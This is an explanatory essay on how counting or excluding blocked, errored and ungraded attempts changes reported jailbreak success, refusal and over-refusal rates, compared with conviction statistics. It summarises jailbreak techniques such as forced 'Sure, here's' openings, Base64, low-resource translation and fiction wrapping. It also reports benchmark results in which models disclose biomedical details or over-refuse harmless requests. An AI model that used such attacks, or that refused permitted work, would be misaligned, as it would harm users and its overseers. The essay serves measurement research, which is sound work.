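# Which attempts count: denominators in reported jailbreak and refusal rates, compared with conviction statistics

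## How jailbreak and refusal rates are computed

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model produce content that its developers trained it to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. Testers try many jailbreaks on a model and report the share that work. They also report how often the model declines to answer, which is correct for a harmful request and a fault for a harmless one. These rates depend on which attempts the tester counts in the denominator. Some requests never reach the model, go to a different model, end in a server error, or produce a response that nobody manages to grade. Including or excluding these attempts changes the published percentage, just as including or excluding dismissed cases changes a conviction rate.

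### The parts of a deployed system

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take a text prompt and write a reply. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a way around that training. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as transforming a plainly harmful request. The attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

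Many companies also put filters around the model. A filter is a separate program, often a language model itself, that classifies text as safe or harmful. An input filter checks the request before the model sees it, and an output filter checks the response before the user does. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the response passes the output filter, and the response is harmful. Earlier studies had mostly tested the model alone. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one filter, so a jailbreak rate measured on the model alone may overstate how often attacks would succeed against the finished product.

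Some systems also have a fallback, which hands a flagged request to another model, usually a weaker one. *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a fallback that developers can switch on for Claude. When a filter flags a request, a second Claude model answers it, and the response names the model that wrote it. Only a filter's decision triggers the handover; if the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an error. The system keeps a record of the handover for about an hour, and during that time it normally sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model. A tester who believes they are attacking one model can therefore spend most of a conversation attacking another.

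### The rates and the judge

The term "attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts or the share of attack goals that drew out harmful content. An attempt is one try at getting the system to do something. A goal is one item on a list of harmful requests, and a tester may make many attempts at it. Chouldechova and colleagues define the rate over attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it over goals and count a goal as a success if any attempt at it works.

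A judge decides whether each response was harmful. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model with written grading instructions, and the choice can greatly change the reported success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small, freely downloadable models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the replies back into English. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes out of 150 for this attack, or 96.0%. A language model judge, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4 out of 150, or 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the language model.

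The reason was that many responses neither refused nor helped. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. But no one kind of judge is always stricter. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the success rate was 0% according to a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, and 37.3% according to the language model.

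The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system declines to answer, but some replies fall between an answer and a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models and sorted the replies into five levels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model deflects or answers a narrower question), direct refusal, and non-responsive. Direct and indirect refusals together made up 30.2% of replies. Adding non-responsive replies raises the figure to 31.5%, and adding partial compliance as well raises it to 47.3%. The paper's headline figure is 30.2%, but its methods section defines that figure as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, which would give 30.4%. The gap is small, but it shows that a definition can shift between planning a test and writing it up.

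Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. The standard example is a question that only looks dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process" in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about stopping a computer program. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) divides the number of direct and indirect refusals of harmless requests by the number of all harmless requests. The refusal rate on harmful requests has a different denominator, and a low value is bad for that rate but good for the over-refusal rate. A single refusal rate over a mixture of requests, like the 30.2% above, cannot separate the two.

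### How an attempt can end

An attempt on a deployed system can end in eight ways. They differ in what the user gets and in how much the tester learns about the model under test (the model whose safety the reported rate is supposed to describe).

| Ending | What the user receives | What the tester learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | The harmful text | The attack got past the model's training, if the judge is right |
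| Harmless answer | Text of no use for the harmful purpose | The attack failed this time, although the model did not refuse |
| Refusal by the model | A message in which the model declines | The model's training held this time |
| Block before the model | An error or an empty reply | Nothing, because the model never saw the request |
| Block after the model | Nothing, or text that breaks off | The model wrote something that the filter flagged, but the tester may be unable to read it |
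| Fallback | An answer from another model | Little or nothing about the first model, and something about the second |
| Technical error | An error message or nothing | Nothing |
| Response that the judge could not grade | Whatever the model wrote | Nothing, until someone grades it another way |

A tester outside the company has to infer how an attempt ended from what the system sends back, and companies report the same outcome differently. On Microsoft's Azure service, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error, the code web servers use for a bad request. If the filter blocks the model's output instead, the service returns a response labeled "content_filter", usually with no text. Anthropic reports blocks by its filters as successful responses labeled "refusal", and its *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that monitoring based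 on error rates will miss them. A script that discards every error as a technical fault would therefore drop blocked prompts on Azure but keep blocked requests on Claude. Anthropic's "refusal" label can also be confusing because it marks a block by a filter, while a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text.

Filters can also fail silently. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it, and the only sign is an error note in the filter results. A harmful answer in the test log may therefore come from a request that ran without the filter.

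A fallback can produce a single reply written by two models. When a reply is streamed to the user as it is written, Anthropic's filter may interrupt the first model partway through, and the second model then continues from the partial text. A judge who sees only the finished text cannot tell which model wrote the harmful part.

Empty replies are also ambiguous. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an empty reply as a refusal only if the request completed normally and the test had an explicit rule for silent refusals. Otherwise they record a technical gap. This seems right, because a dropped connection is not evidence that a model is safe.

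Responses that the judge fails to grade need closer scrutiny than they usually get, because a judge that is itself a safety-trained language model may refuse to grade harmful text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, the judge refused to grade 240 responses. Of these, 197 came from a single type of attack, and 152 of those 197 were successful jailbreaks. Counting the ungraded responses as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

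### Two denominators

A dropped attempt is one that a tester started but that did not end in a graded response from the model under test. This includes attempts that end in a block before the model, a full fallback, a technical error or a response that the judge could not grade. It also includes attempts blocked after the model, unless the tester can see and grade the text that the filter stopped.

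Suppose a tester makes 100 jailbreak attempts. The input filter blocks 20, the model under test responds to the other 80, and the judge finds 8 of those responses harmful. The all-attempts rate divides the successes by all attempts, counting the blocked ones as failures, which gives 8 out of 100, or 8%. The generated-response rate divides the successes only by the attempts to which the model responded, which gives 8 out of 80, or 10%. The generated-response rate therefore depends on where the filter sits. If the filter had blocked the same 20 attempts after the model responded, the model would have produced 100 responses and this rate would also be 8%.

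The gap between the all-attempts rate and the generated-response rate grows with the share of requests that the filter stops. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a small language model on 720 harmful requests, with and without an input filter. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of them, a filter-off rate of 73.2%. With the filter on, it answered 17 of the 720, an all-attempts rate of 2.4%. The filter let only 22 requests through to the model, so the generated-response rate was 17 out of 22, or 77.3%.

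These are answer rates, not strictly attack success rates, because the requests used no jailbreak and an "answer" was any reply that reached the user without matching a search for refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful requests and found that 34 were harmful. Even so, 2.4% and 77.3% both correctly describe the same 17 answers, using different denominators.

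With the filter on, the system also left 27 of 250 harmless requests unanswered, an over-refusal rate of 10.8%. The filter blocked 24 of them, and the model refused the other three.

Software defaults often determine which attempts count in the denominator. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains a testing tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one verdict that the software could not read. Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 1 in 2. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that when a filter blocks a request, Inspect by default still scores the item, typically as zero, so the block looks the same as a genuine failure at the task. Testers can instead set Inspect to treat blocks as errors. If the run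 continues after errors and does not score them, every blocked request then drops out of the denominator.

Wu and colleagues report two success rates, one as a share of all the cases they planned to run and the other as a share of the cases with a definite verdict. They also report coverage, the share of planned cases that got a definite verdict. Across 1,960 planned cases, the success rate was 76.02% and coverage was 89.85%, so the success rate among cases with a definite verdict was about 84.6%. Coverage lets a reader convert one rate into the other and see how many cases lacked a definite verdict, which neither rate shows on its own.

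Which of the eight endings belong in the denominator depends on what the figure is for. A company deciding whether to release a product needs to know how often harmful text reaches users. A researcher who wants to know how the model would behave if someone got past the filter needs a different number, and the 2.4% in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test would badly mislead them.

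## Conviction rates in Japan and Russia with and without dismissed cases

Japan and Russia are both known for convicting more than 99% of defendants. Both figures are correctly calculated, but they exclude many dismissed cases, meaning criminal cases that prosecutors or courts ended without a verdict. Japanese prosecutors drop most of these cases before they reach court, while Russian courts close many of them after receiving the charges. Including dismissed cases in the denominator lowers the conviction rate to around 80% in Russia and about a third in Japan.

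### Japan: prosecutors drop cases before court

A Japanese case usually starts with the police, who must send it to a public prosecutor. According to UNAFEI (2026), a United Nations institute in Japan that trains criminal justice officials, police may instead close very minor cases, such as petty thefts, under guidelines that prosecutors write. In all other cases the prosecutor alone decides whether to prosecute, and a victim cannot bring a private prosecution.

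The *White Paper on Crime 2025* (2025) of Japan's Ministry of Justice gives the numbers for 2024. Police closed the cases of 47,982 people as trivial. Prosecutors sent about 50,000 juvenile cases to family courts and made a decision on 733,088 other people, counting anyone with two separate cases twice. They prosecuted 239,070 and declined to prosecute 494,018. They asked only for a summary order for 158,783 of those they prosecuted, which means a court imposes a fine after reading the documents, without a hearing. So out of every 100 people they made a decision on, prosecutors declined to prosecute 67, sought a summary fine for 22 and sent 11 to a public trial.

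The best-known official defence of Japan's conviction rate followed the case of Carlos Ghosn, a former chairman of Nissan who fled Japan in December 2019 while awaiting trial. The *Wall Street Journal* attacked Japanese justice in two editorials. Mori (2020), in *Response by MORI Masako, Minister of Justice*, replied that Japan indicts only 37% of suspects and that the 99.3% rate is convictions divided by indictments. The ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Japanese Criminal Justice System* repeats the 37% and says that it covers "all suspected criminal cases".

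The 2024 figures do not quite fit that description. Prosecutors indicted 32.6% of all the people they made a decision on. For Penal Code offences alone, which exclude traffic offences and violations of special laws such as the drug laws, the rate was 37.7%. The ministry's 37% therefore probably covers only Penal Code offences.

The 99.3% figure depends less on which cases are counted. Japanese courts of first instance finished the cases of 48,388 people in 2024. They convicted 48,004 and acquitted 92, and the other 292 cases ended in other ways, such as dismissal of the prosecution. The conviction rate was therefore 99.2% of all defendants, or 99.8% of those who got a verdict. The two rates are close because few cases end without a verdict once they reach court.

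Counting suspects who were never indicted lowers the conviction rate a great deal. If prosecutors indict 32.6% of suspects and courts convict about 99% of those, about 32% of suspects are convicted. With the ministry's indictment rate of 37%, the share is about 37%. Both figures leave out people whose cases the police closed as trivial, and counting them would give a lower rate that is just as defensible.

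### Russia: courts close cases after the charges arrive

In 2018, Russian courts convicted 76% of defendants, acquitted 0.25%, and ended nearly all the remaining cases without a verdict. The conviction rate is therefore 76% when the denominator includes all defendants, and 99.7% when it includes only the 76.25% who received a verdict.

Other years show the same pattern. According to The Moscow Times (2018), 957,900 people faced trial in 2017, and courts convicted 744,000 and acquitted 2,900. Convictions therefore made up 77.7% of all defendants but 99.6% of verdicts, which leaves about 211,000 people who were neither convicted nor acquitted. Courts sent only 9,000 of them for compulsory psychiatric treatment. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Only 0.15% of defendants are acquitted* (2023) put convictions at about 80% of defendants in 2022. The rate for 2023 was 78%.

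The most recent full set of figures is for 2024 and comes from Irina Podnosova, the chair of Russia's Supreme Court. Interfax's *Russian courts acquitted 1,800, convicted 543,000 defendants in 2024* (2025) reports that courts convicted 543,000 people and ended the prosecution of 126,000 others, including the 1,800 they acquitted. The conviction rate was therefore 81.2% of all defendants and 99.7% of verdicts. Excluding the acquittals, courts dismissed the cases of 124,200 defendants, or 18.6% of the total. This is below the 22 to 25% usually given for Russia, so that range is out of date. Between 2018 and 2024, the conviction rate over all defendants rose by about five percentage points, and the rate over verdicts did not change.

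These figures can no longer be checked at their source. The Judicial Department of the Supreme Court used to publish national statistics, but in April 2026 it took two decades of them offline (The Moscow Times, *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access*, 2026). In May, the department said they would stay closed for 20 years (Goble, *Judicial Statistics Gathered by Russian Supreme Court to Remain Classified*, 2026). Individual courts still release their own decisions, but there are more than 2,000 courts, and no other body adds up their results.

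The department had not published its 2025 statistics either, according to The Insider's *Rights groups say Russia convicted more than 2,000 people on "terrorism" charges* (2026). The Supreme Court chair's annual speech, *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026), reports that 125,000 people were sent to prison in 2025, or 26% of those convicted, which implies about 480,000 convictions. This total is only the numerator of a conviction rate, which can't be calculated without the number of terminated cases.

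Even Russia's 81% is not comparable with Japan's 32%, because the Russian count begins when a case reaches court and the Japanese count begins earlier. The political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann told The Insider that a ruling is the last stage of a criminal case and that a great deal falls away before it. Comparing the two figures would make Russia look far harsher than Japan only because the counts start at different stages. The closest to a fair comparison starts both counts in court, where Japan convicts 99.2% of defendants and Russia 81.2%.

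### Canada and the United States

In most of Canada, police lay criminal charges and prosecutors often drop cases afterwards, so the dropped cases appear in the court statistics. In 2017–18, according to Statistics Canada, adult courts convicted 62% of the people charged and acquitted 3.6%. Prosecutors withdrew or stayed about a third of the cases. Excluding those cases raises the conviction rate to 94.5%. The Canadian trial lawyer Kim Schofield has proposed a third rate, roughly 50%, that excludes guilty pleas and deals.

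People mostly bring up the United States to defend Japan, often claiming that US federal courts would show a 99.8% conviction rate if they counted as Japan does. The usual source is an article in *Justice Denied*, a magazine about wrongful convictions, which is weak evidence for a national statistic. The federal courts' own tables are a better source. According to the Pew Research Center's analysis of them, 71,954 defendants had their cases decided in the year to September 2022. Of these, 89.5% pleaded guilty, 1.9% were convicted at trial, 0.4% were acquitted at trial and 8.2% had their cases dismissed.

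The American conviction rate would be about 91% under Japan's stated method, which divides convictions by indictments. It reaches 99.6% only if dismissed cases are also excluded. There is a reasonable argument for excluding them, because a Japanese prosecutor would have dropped many such cases before indictment, and so they would not have counted. The claim is therefore roughly right about the size of the effect, but 99.8% is a little too high and the calculation should not be called "Japan's method".

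| Courts and year | Convictions out of all defendants | Convictions out of verdicts and guilty pleas | Defendants whose cases ended without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, formal trials, 2024 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| Russia, 2018 | 76% | 99.7% | about 24% |
| Russia, 2024 | 81.2% | 99.7% | 18.6% |
| Canada, 2017–18 | 62% | 94.5% | about a third |
| US federal courts, 2022 | 91.4% | 99.6% | 8.2% |

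The conviction rates of three very different legal systems differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points when only verdicts and pleas count. Russia's 99.7% does not by itself show that its system is rigged, since the American rate is 99.6%. The rates over all defendants differ much more, partly because prosecutors decide at different stages whether to drop a case. If prosecutors across Canada reviewed cases before the police laid charges, and dropped the same ones then, Canada's rate would rise from 62% to about 94% with no change in verdicts.

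### Why prosecutors and courts drop cases

Whether a dismissed case belongs in the denominator depends partly on why it ended. The White Paper lists the reasons for 156,264 people whom Japanese prosecutors declined to prosecute in 2024, leaving out traffic cases:

| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of prosecution | 106,499 | 68.2% |
| Insufficient evidence | 38,072 | 24.4% |
| Missing or withdrawn complaint | 5,896 | 3.8% |
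| Insanity | 296 | 0.2% |
| Other, such as an expired time limit or the suspect's death | 5,501 | 3.5% |

Japanese prosecutors suspend prosecution when they think the evidence is sufficient but see no need for a trial. They may weigh the suspect's age and character, the gravity of the offence, and what the suspect did afterwards. With traffic cases included, suspensions make up 87% of all decisions not to prosecute, so prosecutors believe they could convict most of the people they decide not to prosecute.

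Both simple ways of counting suspended cases therefore look wrong. Treating a suspension as an acquittal implies that the state tried to prove guilt and failed, when it chose not to try. Treating it as a conviction would label someone guilty on a prosecutor's judgment alone, without a chance to answer in court. A middle course is to count only cases dropped for lack of evidence as failures. Excluding traffic cases, prosecutors indicted 105,817 people and dropped cases against 38,072 for lack of evidence. If courts convict about 99% of the people indicted, the rate over these two groups is about 73%. This is probably the most informative single figure for Japan, but it depends on the reason the prosecutor recorded. A prosecutor with doubts about a case could also record it as a suspension, and no court would check.

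Russian courts can dismiss a case on non-exonerating grounds, which leaves the defendant neither convicted nor exonerated. *Прекращение уголовного дела по нереабилитирующим основаниям* (Arutyunyan, 2023) is a study of court practice in these dismissals. Typically, a first-time defendant accused of a less serious crime makes amends and reconciles with the victim, and the court closes the case. A court can also end a case without a conviction but order the defendant to pay a court fine, the subject of *Судебный штраф* (Klenova and Lazareva, 2024). A defendant who wants to clear their name can refuse the dismissal and insist on a verdict, but the low acquittal rate makes this risky.

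### Whether selection explains the 99%

The Japanese ministry explains its high conviction rate by saying that prosecutors indict only when they have a high probability of winning, so courts mostly see strong cases. J. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen made a similar argument in *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* (2001). They tested whether judges convict because acquitting would hurt their careers. Using data on 321 judges, they found that judges who acquitted did have worse careers afterwards, but only those who had acquitted on points of statutory or constitutional law, often in politically charged cases. Judges who found that prosecutors had charged the wrong person did not suffer. They concluded that prosecutors with small budgets and too few staff bring only the most obviously guilty defendants to court.

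Later events partly support this. In 2009 Japan introduced lay judges, ordinary citizens who decide serious cases together with professional judges. Prosecutors indicted 56.8% of homicide and attempted homicide suspects in 2006 and 28.2% in 2017. They seem to have been adjusting to a less predictable court, although the ministry points out that the decline began before the reform.

Critics accept that prosecutors select cases but doubt that this is reassuring. Keiichi Muraoka, a law professor at Hakuoh University, attributes the many suspended prosecutions to an excessive fear of losing and damaging the office's reputation. Others object that police and prosecutors can hold a suspect for up to 23 days before indictment and question them without a lawyer present. A case may therefore look strong only because the suspect confessed in order to go home. The ministry rejects the charge of "hostage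 justice" and notes that judges must approve detention and that officials record many interrogations. Mori has since become more critical. In August 2026, she called for outside monitoring of the justice system and criticised the prosecutors' monopoly on indictment, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's *Former Justice Minister Masako Mori takes a stand against prosecutorial misconduct* (2026).

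The conviction rate cannot settle this dispute, because prosecutors choose cases by predicting what the court will do. Suppose they indict only when they expect to win 99 times out of 100. If courts then became much more willing to convict, prosecutors could bring weaker cases and still win just as often. The same high conviction rate is therefore consistent with careless prosecutors and compliant courts, as well as with strict prosecutors and fair courts.

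Comparing different kinds of trial in the same country gives better evidence, and in Russia that evidence is mixed. Russia's judicial leadership also says that prosecutors weed out weak cases before trial. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet and so hardly neutral, reports a Russian lawyer's reply that juries acquit 20 to 25% of defendants, against about 0.3% in Russian courts overall. *Суды с участием присяжных в 2018-2021 годах*, Khodzhaeva's more detached statistical survey of Russian jury trials, also finds a high share of acquittals by juries in district courts, but higher courts overturned most of them. If the weeding out of weak cases fully explained Russia's low acquittal rate, juries should rarely acquit either, because the same state prosecutors bring their cases. The comparison is imperfect, because a Russian defendant has to ask for a jury, and people who admit the charge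 have little reason to.

Private prosecutions support the view that selection by prosecutors contributes to Russia's high conviction rate. In these minor cases the victim brings the charge, so no state prosecutor has screened it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Guilty-oriented justice* (2023) lists them among the three kinds of case in which a Russian defendant has a real chance of acquittal, alongside jury trials and charges against law enforcement officers. Selection and bias among professional judges both seem to raise the conviction rate, but the published rates are not enough to separate their effects.

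The pressure on prosecutors is more explicit in China. Courts there acquitted 825 of the 1.16 million people tried in 2013, a conviction rate of 99.93%. According to the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group that follows Chinese courts, several local prosecutors' offices had adopted a "zero acquittal" policy, under which an acquittal counts against the office in performance reviews. Prosecutors respond by withdrawing cases they expect to lose. If an office has 1,000 cases and 10 are likely to end in acquittal, withdrawing those 10 raises its conviction rate from 99% to 100% without adding any convictions.

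### What carries over to AI tests

The stage at which an attempt drops out also affects the rates reported in AI tests. A filter that blocks a request before the model sees it resembles a Japanese prosecutor's decision to drop a case, because the attempt never reaches the stage that the generated-response rate measures. A block after the model has responded is closer to a Russian termination, because the attempt reached that stage but was never graded. Moving the same decision from one stage to the other changes the rate, as moving the decision to drop a case would change the conviction rate in Canada.

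The reason for dropping an attempt matters too. Japan's figures would be much harder to interpret if the ministry reported 156,264 dropped cases without separating those dropped out of leniency from those dropped for weak evidence. A test report that groups blocks, server errors and ungraded responses under "excluded" is hard to interpret for the same reason.

It also matters who decides which cases count. Prosecutors choose which cases to drop and then take credit for the conviction rate, and an AI company that tests its own product can be in a similar position. But while a prosecutor looks better after dropping doubtful cases, a company that drops blocked attempts raises its own attack success rate, as when 8% became 10% in the earlier example, so it has a reason to keep them in. A company whose reviewers dismiss reported jailbreaks is more like the Chinese prosecutor, since each dismissal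 removes a successful attack from the count.

When a prosecutor suspends a case, nobody finds out whether the suspect was guilty, so counting the suspension as an acquittal is unfair. When a filter blocks a request for weapon instructions, the user does not get them, so someone asking whether the product is safe can fairly count the block as a failed attack. The block resembles a dismissal only for someone asking about the model behind the filter, because nobody knows how the model would have responded.

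Selection may also affect the two rates differently. Prosecutors raise the conviction rate by dropping weak cases, but there is no particular reason to expect a filter to let through the requests that the model is most likely to answer. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the model answered 77.3% of the requests that got past the filter and 73.2% of all requests with the filter off. Only 22 requests got past the filter, so a gap that small could easily be chance.

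An AI tester can also switch the filter off, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did, and find out at least part of what would have happened in the missing cases. Japan's justice ministry has no way to put its 106,499 suspended cases on trial to see how many would have ended in conviction.

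## How leaving out dropped attempts changes a rate

Suppose a tester makes N attempts. A filter blocks b of them before they reach the model, and s of the others draw out harmful content. The all-attempts rate is s/N, and the generated-response rate is s/(N − b), which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − b/N). This factor depends only on b/N, the share of attempts the filter blocked, so a more lenient judge would raise both rates but leave their ratio unchanged.

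| Share of attempts blocked | Factor | An all-attempts rate of 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 80% | 5 | 10% |
| 97.5% | 40 | 80% |

A real test produced a result as extreme as the last row. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests ability, not safety, with questions hidden in stories. Anthropic's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, or 97.5%, and one more attempt failed for technical reasons. The 14 answers that came back scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1. The model's average is about 2% if the 586 dropped attempts count as zero, and at least 91% if they are left out.

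Leaving out blocks can lower a refusal rate, although it can raise an attack success rate. If the model itself refuses r requests, a tester who counts blocks as refusals gets a refusal rate of (r + b)/N, and one who leaves them out gets r/(N − b), which is never higher. Each block counted as a refusal adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the refusal rate, which pulls it towards 100%, but adds one only to the denominator of the attack success rate, which pulls that rate towards zero.

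When the tester leaves out blocks on harmful requests, the system looks less safe because more attacks seem to work and the system seems to refuse less. On harmless requests, a low refusal rate is good, so the same omission makes the system look better. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's guardrail test shows both effects. Leaving out blocks raises the share of harmful requests answered from 2.4% to 77.3%, but it lowers over-refusal from 27 of 250 harmless requests (10.8%) to 3 of 226 (1.3%). Users still encounter the blocks that the rate leaves out. OpenAI warned people trying the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that safeguards might occasionally interfere with legitimate work.

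### BioDisclose: 93 blocked requests

Zhu, Liu and Gu (July 2026) report the results of their biomedical safety test, *BioDisclose*, with both denominators. They wrote 24 scenarios in which someone seeks help with dangerous or forbidden biomedical work, such as getting around a laboratory's containment rules. They presented each scenario as role-play, as part of an academic document, as historical research and as a series of smaller questions. They worded each of these four versions in five ways and sent the resulting 480 prompts to five commercial systems.

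They graded every response on a four-level scale: a refusal, general concepts only, detailed technical information, or a complete procedure that someone could carry out. Their main figure is the share of prompts that produced either of the last two, called "detailed disclosures" below. A response that opens with a refusal and then gives the details counts as a disclosure. A blocked request counts as a refusal, because the user gets no answer.

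| System | Blocked | Detailed disclosures | Share of all 480 requests | Share of generated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 44 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 103 | 21.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 176 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 236 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 307 | 64.0% | 64.0% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol had visible blocks, on 19.4% of its requests. Leaving those requests out multiplies each of its success rates by 480/387, or 1.24. The share of responses that gave at least general concepts rises from 26.5% to 32.8%, and the share that gave a complete procedure rises from 0.8% to 1.0%.

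Leaving out blocked requests lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate from 73.5% to 67.2%. It gave at least general concepts in 127 of 480 cases, which leaves 353 refusals. Of these, 93 were blocks, so the model itself refused 260 of the 387 requests it received. "Refusal" is a slightly loose term here, since the lowest grade also covers replies that steer the user towards something safe without openly declining.

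Zhu and colleagues use 21.5% as GPT-5.6 Sol's main result and give 26.6% as a sensitivity check, a recalculation that shows how much a result depends on one choice. Changing the denominator moves the model's rate by about five points and leaves it in second place. The small number of scenarios creates more uncertainty. The 20 prompts built from each scenario are closely related, so the researchers calculated their margins of error from the 24 scenarios, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 29.6%. The next section discusses whether the main figure should include blocks.

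The zero for Claude Sonnet 5 is a little surprising, because in *EnigmaForge* Anthropic's filter blocked the same model on 155 of 600 attempts at story problems, which sound less alarming than requests about pathogens. The filter may have behaved differently during the two tests. But because Anthropic labels blocks "refusal", a test script could also have recorded some of Claude's blocks as ordinary refusals. That mistake would not change the 9.2% all-attempts rate, since both outcomes count as failed attacks. It would make the generated-response rate too low, because the blocked requests would still be in the denominator.

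### Bounds on what the model would have done

Neither 21.5% nor 26.6% measures how GPT-5.6 Sol would have handled the 93 requests it never received. Surveys have the same problem when people don't answer. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989), the economist Charles Manski proposed using known limits on the missing outcomes to set limits on the average over everyone.

Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the overall rate is a weighted average of the rate among cases with known outcomes and the rate among missing cases. Only the rate among the missing cases is unknown, and it must lie between 0% and 100%. For a jailbreak test, the filter-off rate must therefore lie between s/N, if the model would have refused every blocked request, and (s + b)/N, if it would have answered every one. These limits differ by b/N, the blocked share.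 *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this field, calls such limits worst-case bounds because they rest on no assumptions about the missing data. A jailbreak test does need one assumption, that the model treats the requests it already saw the same way when the filter is off.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower bound is 103 of 480, or 21.5%, and the upper bound is 196 of 480, or 40.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 36.7% falls between them, so GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed less as deployed in this test, but the results don't show which underlying model would disclose less without a filter. DeepSeek's 49.2% and Qwen's 64.0% are above the upper bound, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have disclosed less than either of them even with no filter.

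To do worse than Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to give detailed disclosures in response to at least 74 of the 93 blocked requests, or about 80%. It did so for 26.6% of the requests it received. A rate that much higher seems unlikely, but the 480 results can't rule it out without an assumption about the blocked requests.

The bounds are much less useful for rare outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol gave four complete procedures, so its rate of complete procedures with the filter off could be anything from 0.8% to 20.2%. The other four systems range from 0.2% to 5.8%, so the underlying model could rank anywhere from second best to worst. This is a problem because the most dangerous outcomes are usually the rarest, and they are the ones companies build filters to stop.

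More prompts would not narrow the bounds. If the filter kept blocking 19.4% of requests, the bounds would still be 19.4 points apart after 48,000 prompts, whereas a confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows. Manski likewise distinguishes statistical imprecision, which more data can reduce, from identification problems, which only better data can reduce.

Running the blocked requests with the filter off would give better data. Outside researchers usually can't do that on a commercial system, but some testers get the access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests of the model without its API-level safeguards, which OpenAI applies around the model when software sends it requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.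 So it's not safe to assume that the model would have refused all 93.

Adding a safeguard sometimes changes how models rank. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) measured attacks on AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, with and without a guardrail. Without the guardrail, the attack success rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.8 (33.7%) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (40.1%). With it, Claude's rate was the higher of the two, at 23.8% compared with 14.5%.

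### Why the generated-response rate is not the filter-off rate

The 26.6% figure is an accurate estimate of how the model behaves without its filter only if the model would have answered blocked requests as often as it answered the others. An invented example shows what happens otherwise.

A tester makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are crude and 800 are disguised. The filter catches every crude attempt and misses every disguised one. The model would answer 10 of the crude requests, or 5%, because its own training also recognises most of them. It answers 80 of the disguised ones, or 10%. The same test then gives three rates:

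| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-attempts | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Filter-off | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Generated-response | 80 / 800 | 10% |

The filter removed the requests easiest for the model to refuse, so the remaining requests are harder than the tester's full list. The generated-response rate therefore makes the model look weaker than it is on that list. The all-attempts rate makes it look stronger, because it counts as refusals 10 requests that the model would have answered.

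The filter-off rate can be higher than both of the other rates. If the model would have answered 60 of the 200 crude requests, the filter-off rate would be 14%. The all-attempts and generated-response rates would still be 8% and 10%, so no one could tell from the filtered results that the filter-off rate was higher.

Real tests show this range of behaviour. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran harmful requests with and without a filter on two freely downloadable models, InternVL3 and Pixtral. They published the number of blocks and successes for each set of 100 requests, which is enough to calculate all three rates. Llama Guard 3 screened the plain-text requests, and another filter, WildGuard, screened the requests disguised by two methods (A and B below).

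| Model and requests | Blocked | All-attempts | Generated-response | Filter-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, plain | 81 | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| Pixtral, plain | 81 | 9% | 47% | 45% |
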